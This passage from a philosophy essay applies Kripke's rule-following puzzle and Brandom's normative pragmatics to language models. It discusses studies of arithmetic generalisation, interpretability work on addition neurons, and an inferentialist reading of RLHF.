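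Sebastian Rödl, another critic whom Reinikainen discusses, presents the same two standpoints as a dilemma. An interpreter who says "That is correct" and means only that the community accepts it has not submitted to a standard, but if she does submit to one, she has used the notion of a standard without explaining it. Lauer accepts both halves of the dilemma but denies that they refute Brandom, since people need both standpoints and can move between them. This is the most convincing answer to the charge of circularity, but accepting it means giving up the claim to have explained standards in terms of something else.

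Lauer says that nobody can understand a practice from outside as conferring any contents *in particular*. The observer can tell that Ana and Ben are talking, but not that they are talking about copper. So her description, however detailed, does not single out copper from its gerrymandered rivals. Only an interpreter can do that, by using the word "copper" herself.

### Whether refusing to reduce norms solves the problem

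Brandom does not try to derive a standard from behaviour, so the fact that behaviour fits many patterns does not refute him. His account escapes the objection in this limited sense, as would any other account that treated norms as irreducible.

But calling norms irreducible does not specify which norm a speaker is subject to. Something is "quopper" if it is copper and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is nickel and nobody examines it before then. "Ana is committed to the bar's being copper" and "Ana is committed to the bar's being quopper" both use the word "committed". As Hattiangadi says, normative vocabulary has not helped if nothing makes one of these sentences true rather than the other.

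Brandom could hold that Ana's commitment to the bar's being copper is simply a fact with no further explanation, though this answer would be uninformative. But he also thinks that people institute their own commitments. Suppose two communities are exactly alike in all non-normative respects, including their behaviour, dispositions, history and surroundings. If their norms could still differ, with one community meaning copper and the other quopper, nothing either community did would explain the difference, and it is hard to see how they could have instituted it. If their norms could not differ, then the non-normative facts do determine which norm is in force, and it is reasonable to ask how. A philosopher can hold that no general answer can be given without normative words, but this does not explain how those facts determine the norm.

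Brandom would probably say that nobody can take the standpoint the question requires. To compare copper with quopper, we have to use words that already have norms. If an interpreter who used "copper" to mean quopper watched Ana, he would report that she was talking about "copper", and his report would mean that she was talking about quopper. We can call him wrong, since we use the word for copper, but he could say the same of us, and Brandom holds that there is no neutral judge. But this shows only that each side will find its own reading natural. Millikan noticed something similar about the sentence "By 'plus' I mean plus", which is true whatever "plus" means.

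The regularity theorist could use the same strategy. He could say that the pattern in Ana's behaviour is whichever one *we* find when we describe her in our own words, and refuse to say what makes our words stand for copper. Brandom would object that the theorist has relied on norms, because our words have correct uses. This is the normativity objection again, and an anti-normativist will reply that correct uses need not involve any "ought". Both accounts select a pattern by using the interpreter's language to choose between copper and quopper, and neither explains what makes the words in that language stand for copper.

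## What a trained network has generalised to

With people, nobody can list everything that shaped their use of a word. With a neural network, engineers nearly can. A network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs come close to those in a finite set of examples. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. If such a model answers "125" to "68 + 57 =", and that sum was not among its examples, people say that it has *generalised* from them and has learnt to add. This combines three claims:

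1. The examples fit many functions.
2. Training produces one particular function, which fits the examples at least roughly.
3. That function is the right one.

Claim 1 holds for any finite set of examples, as the pupil's series showed. Claim 2 is easier to establish for a network than for Jones. Once training stops, the parameters determine an output for every input the network can accept, provided the software always picks the most likely next piece of text. An engineer can find out what the network would output for an unfamiliar sum by running it. Claim 3 does not follow from Claims 1 and 2.

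### Inductive bias

An *inductive bias* is whatever leads a learning procedure to one function rather than another when both fit its examples. A program that can fit only straight lines will continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because 2n is the only straight line through those points. A program that can fit only polynomials whose leading term is n⁴ will continue with 34. Both programs had the same examples, so the difference comes from their inductive biases.

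A network's bias comes from its architecture (how its parts are connected and how it receives its input), its initial parameters and the method of adjusting them. For example, in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers of up to 20 digits. One version received the sums as plain text. Another also received labels that helped it match up the columns of digits, but no instructions for carrying.

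| Length of the numbers | Plain text | With column labels |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 digits, as in training | 76.1% | 91.8% |
| 21 or 22 digits | 0% | 72.9% |
| 23 or 24 digits | 0% | 34.2% |

The same kind of training led to two functions that differ far more on long numbers than on short ones, and the labels explain most of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the plain version also did worse on lengths it had trained on.

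So inductive bias explains how claims 1 and 2 can both be true, but it doesn't establish claim 3. Suppose an engineer builds in a component that makes the output 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, and then trains the network on smaller sums. The network will compute quaddition, and the explanation has the same form as before. The examples fit more than one function, and the architecture determined which one the network learned. We call the column labels a good bias and the extra component a bad one because we already want sums.

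There is nothing wrong with judging a network this way. Kripke's objection to relying on a designer's intentions matters only to someone trying to explain what people mean. Someone who wants to know only whether a network adds as we do can use our addition as the standard. But then the standard comes from us, not from the network's regular behaviour or its bias.

### Ten models and a supplied rule

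Barman and colleagues use Kripke to criticise how researchers test language models, arguing that success on a finite set of new cases cannot show that a model has acquired a rule. They tested ten models that anyone can download, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. None was a frontier model, and none had a calculator or other tools. Barman and colleagues also switched off the "thinking" mode in which some Qwen models reason at length before answering.

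One experiment used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. For each pair, the models had to solve the second problem directly, write a formula for the first, such as (a − b − c)d, and then each apply its own formula to the quantities in the second.

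The largest Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, solved 91.6 per cent of the problems directly and 86.9 per cent with its own formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent directly but only 72.0 per cent with its own formula. Testing only direct answers would have missed this difference.

In the hardest version, the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, and Qwen3-32B's score with its own formula fell to 43.5 per cent. It wrote 191 correct formulas in both versions, and got the right answer from 181 of them with the original quantities but from only 90 with the larger ones. Its score for solving the problems directly also fell, to 36.4 per cent, or 45.3 per cent when the researchers told it which quantity was which. The difficulty was therefore mainly with long arithmetic, not with applying a formula as such.

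In another experiment, the prompt contained a rule for addition. Each model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, remove the last digits, and repeat until no digits were left. It had to record every step before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B went from 82 right to 0.

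According to the paper's main text, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums came from executing the rule correctly. According to an appendix, even more lenient scoring found no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. On either count, most of the correct sums did not come from the recorded steps. For 55900 + 40560, the model recorded a 0 as the new digit at every step, so its steps lead to 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460. A pupil who did the sum in his head and wrote nonsense as his working would produce something similar.

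The same thing happened in geometry, where the researchers supplied a criterion and asked 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. The model OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent correctly, not much better than guessing, and gave a sound derivation for only 17.6 per cent.

### What a collapse on long numbers shows

Barman and colleagues infer that the models have not acquired the rule for addition. They say that a model that had learnt addition should also work on longer numbers, while the accuracy of one that had learnt only regularities in its training data should collapse on them, "as the plus/quus problem predicts".

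But Kripke's argument makes no such prediction. Suppose a network gave the right sum in every test, with numbers of up to a million digits. Its record would still be finite and fit a function that gives 5 for longer numbers. The sceptic can therefore ask the same question about a flawless adder as about one that fails at 21 digits. Discovering a failure at 21 digits is valuable because it shows that the network is not disposed to give sums at that length, but this is a different point from the sceptic's.

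The failure also does not show on its own that the network was not adding. Jones does worse on long sums too, and we still say that he means addition. The authors expect even a rule-follower's accuracy to fall gradually, because of limits on memory or precision, and contrast this with the abrupt fall they found in several models. But an abrupt fall is not a reliable sign that a system was not adding, since a pocket calculator may give the right sum up to 99,999,999 and an error message for anything larger.

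Some of the declines are also less abrupt than they look. Suppose a model makes independent slips at a constant rate per digit and gets 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right. Sums with 35-digit numbers have seven times as many digits, so it should get 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of them right. Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent, which is fairly close. On the same assumption, Llama-3.1-70B should have fallen from 82 to 25 per cent, but it fell to zero, so something besides occasional slips must have gone wrong. This is even clearer for the plain-text version of Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 76 per cent to zero with one or two extra digits. The authors acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to add it to another, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

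They propose that models need *abstraction*, which replaces particular quantities with variables, and *recursion*, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own results. Both are worth testing, but neither answers the sceptic. Any model will have applied "repeat until both numbers are zero" only finitely many times, and those applications also fit "repeat until both numbers are zero or a trillion steps have passed". Their own reply to people who appeal to dispositions is of the same kind.

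### Looking inside

A network's internal workings might settle which function it has learnt, even if its behaviour doesn't. Researchers can read every parameter of an open model and change parts of it while it runs, which nobody can do with Jones's brain.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with its activity on a different prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, they used this method to find a small group of *neurons*, the individual units in each layer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, some 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough for the model to do arithmetic well.

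Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the probability of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer, though no single neuron computes it. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

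In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, although it represents the months internally in one. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually answered with the sum for the month question.

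They traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in a single layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group helps to compute the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, those remainders are 0, 2, 2, 2, 22 and 22.

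These two accounts are less opposed than they sound. A neuron that responds to odd sums is a crude heuristic on its own, but it can also be one component of an adder. Nikankin and colleagues studied sixteen layers and four operations, while Feucht and colleagues concentrated on one layer and one operation. Nikankin and colleagues regard features based on remainders as only part of the mechanism. Whether the whole mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on how one groups its parts.

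Both studies rule out some accounts of how the models get their answers, such as looking up memorised sums or stepping round a circle of months, but it is less clear that they single out addition. The numbers 14 and 114 leave the same remainder for all six divisors, so the 28 neurons, taken alone, would be adding modulo 100, much as the 8-bit adder adds modulo 256. Feucht and colleagues observed an "echo", in which copying activity from a month question sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. They suggest that questions about months never require a hundreds digit, and think their search probably missed neurons with larger periods. They may well be right, but, as with the adder, the connections of these 28 neurons don't determine whether they are a complete device for adding modulo 100 or an incomplete device for addition.

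The method also requires researchers to choose a quantity, such as the sum, before they search the network for activity that behaves like it. The addition task used numbers from 1 to 100, so no sum exceeded 200. If the researchers had searched instead for a quantity that equals the sum up to 200 and equals 5 after that, they would have found the same neurons and been just as successful. It is sensible to prefer the sum, but the reason for doing so doesn't come from the experiment.

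### A fault in the network or a different function

The model gives the wrong answer when asked which month comes twenty months after October. The correct sum is 20 + 10 = 30, which gives June. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from month questions into addition prompts, they recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, even for questions like this that the model had answered wrongly. In those cases, the model seems to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

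This would help anyone who wanted to repair the model, because it shows where to look. But the conversion is faulty only by the standard of the calendar. The model also computes, without error, whatever function from questions to months it actually computes. A researcher who looks inside the model can find the stage at which its processing departs from the calendar, but only if they have already chosen the calendar as the standard.

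A fault in a single neuron raises the same difficulty. Nikankin and colleagues attribute some wrong answers to heuristics with "imperfect recall". For example, one neuron is active for most prompts whose first number is even, but not for "226 − 68 =". One could call it an imperfect detector of even numbers or a perfect detector of a slightly gerrymandered set. They matched a neuron to a heuristic if the two overlapped by more than 60 per cent. They admit that they defined the heuristics by patterns people can recognise, although they aimed to find the abstractions that the models themselves use.

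Better information inside a network doesn't guarantee better answers either. Barman and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits. They could read the last digit of a sum from the first version's internal activity 12.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Extra training signals raised this to 84.8 per cent in the second version, but it still gave the right sum only 0.1 per cent of the time with numbers of 18 or 19 digits.

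Everybody agrees on the standard in arithmetic, but in ordinary language a researcher may test a model against a rule that competent speakers don't follow. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people depart from rule-based generalisations in many cases. For example, a test based on the rule that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" would count "went" as a mistake. A model may fail such a test because it has learnt the language more accurately than the test's rule describes it.

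### Conforming without following

Even a network that always gave the right sum might only conform to the rule of addition without following it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this is true of language models and the rules they conform to. Drawing on Brandom's idea of scorekeeping, he says that a rule-follower must belong to a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what it does and ask it for a justification. People assess the sentences that models produce, but the models do not take on commitments or assess anyone.

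Fenoglio's criterion, which he calls *positional*, is whether others can challenge and sanction a participant, and whether the participant bears the consequences when they withdraw its entitlements. No behavioural evidence could therefore show that a model meets the criterion, however capable the model became. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire such a position under future institutional arrangements.

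On this view, it makes no difference whether a model gets 39 or 100 per cent of long sums right. That fits how we treat children and calculators, since a child who makes many mistakes may still be following the rule of addition, while a reliable pocket calculator is not. Fenoglio supports his criterion with Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what is correct. But a community's corrections are also finite and fit many patterns. Belonging to a practice may explain why a child is answerable to *some* rule, but it doesn't explain why that rule is addition rather than quaddition.

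Another test looks for guidance, which is part of what separates a child who adds 2 from one who copies numerals off house doors. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes an experiment with rare *bigrams*, or two-symbol sequences. In one condition, the prompt merely contained the bigrams. In another, it presented them as the meaningful units of a new language and told the model to write a story of about 20 sentences in it. Mere exposure to the bigrams affected all five models, so none was guided only by the instruction, though GPT-4o came closest. But even before any cleaning of the outputs, researchers could reliably distinguish the effect of the instruction from that of exposure in every model except Llama.

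This is evidence that the instruction itself helped to produce the stories, but it doesn't settle which rule the models took the instruction to express. The instruction "add 2" also guided the pupil, even though he wrote 1004 after 1000.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that start without a language and develop signals while learning through rewards to perform a task together. It argues that their signalling is a language game in Wittgenstein's sense because it has regular use, public criteria of correctness and a place in coordinated activity. It says that whether the agents *follow* a rule or merely act in accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that "the structural facts are the same either way". This seems right about regular use and coordination, but public criteria of correctness are not the same kind of structural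 fact. An observer can record which signals led to a reward, but calling the others incorrect requires the step from sanctions to norms that Brandom criticised.

### An inferentialist reading of language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than its rivals do. They say we can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions or consciousness, because it explains content by norms of language use rather than by mental states.

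Arai and Tsugawa rely mainly on *material inference*, which is inference that depends on what the words mean and not on logical form. An example is "This is an apple, so it is a fruit." Some philosophers hold that this inference tacitly includes the premise that all apples are fruit, but Sellars and Brandom hold that it is good as it stands. According to Arai and Tsugawa, language models also go directly from the one sentence to the other, because they learn inferences from their training texts and nobody programs them with rules of logic. If so, the models don't need the extra premises that the Tortoise demanded from Achilles. Arai and Tsugawa add that a model trained only on text fits a more extreme inferentialism than Brandom's, because he includes perception among the circumstances in which it is correct to make a claim.

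This is a plausible account of how models arrive at conclusions. But Brandom identifies meaning with the inferences that are *correct*, while Arai and Tsugawa say that models derive their inferences from statistical patterns. If enough people wrote that a thing must attract magnets because it is copper, a model could learn to infer that too. We need a standard other than the pattern in the texts to call this inference a mistake, which is Brandom's original complaint against regularity theories.

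The authors look for a normative element in a later stage of training, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give answers scores that agree with these choices. For a question x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its training reduces the average of

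−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two scores are equal, this quantity is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 3 points more, it is about 0.05. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

This resembles the practice at the hut, where the members punish anyone who enters without the right leaf. The formula contains only pairs of answers that people have compared. If nobody has compared answers about copper and magnets, the formula does not directly constrain which of them should score higher. Many scoring functions therefore fit people's choices, and the reward model's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

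People can also choose badly, for instance by preferring a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one. Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on this kind of feedback. Their theory faces the same objection as other theories that make agreement the final authority, since the people giving feedback could all be wrong about whether magnets stick to copper.
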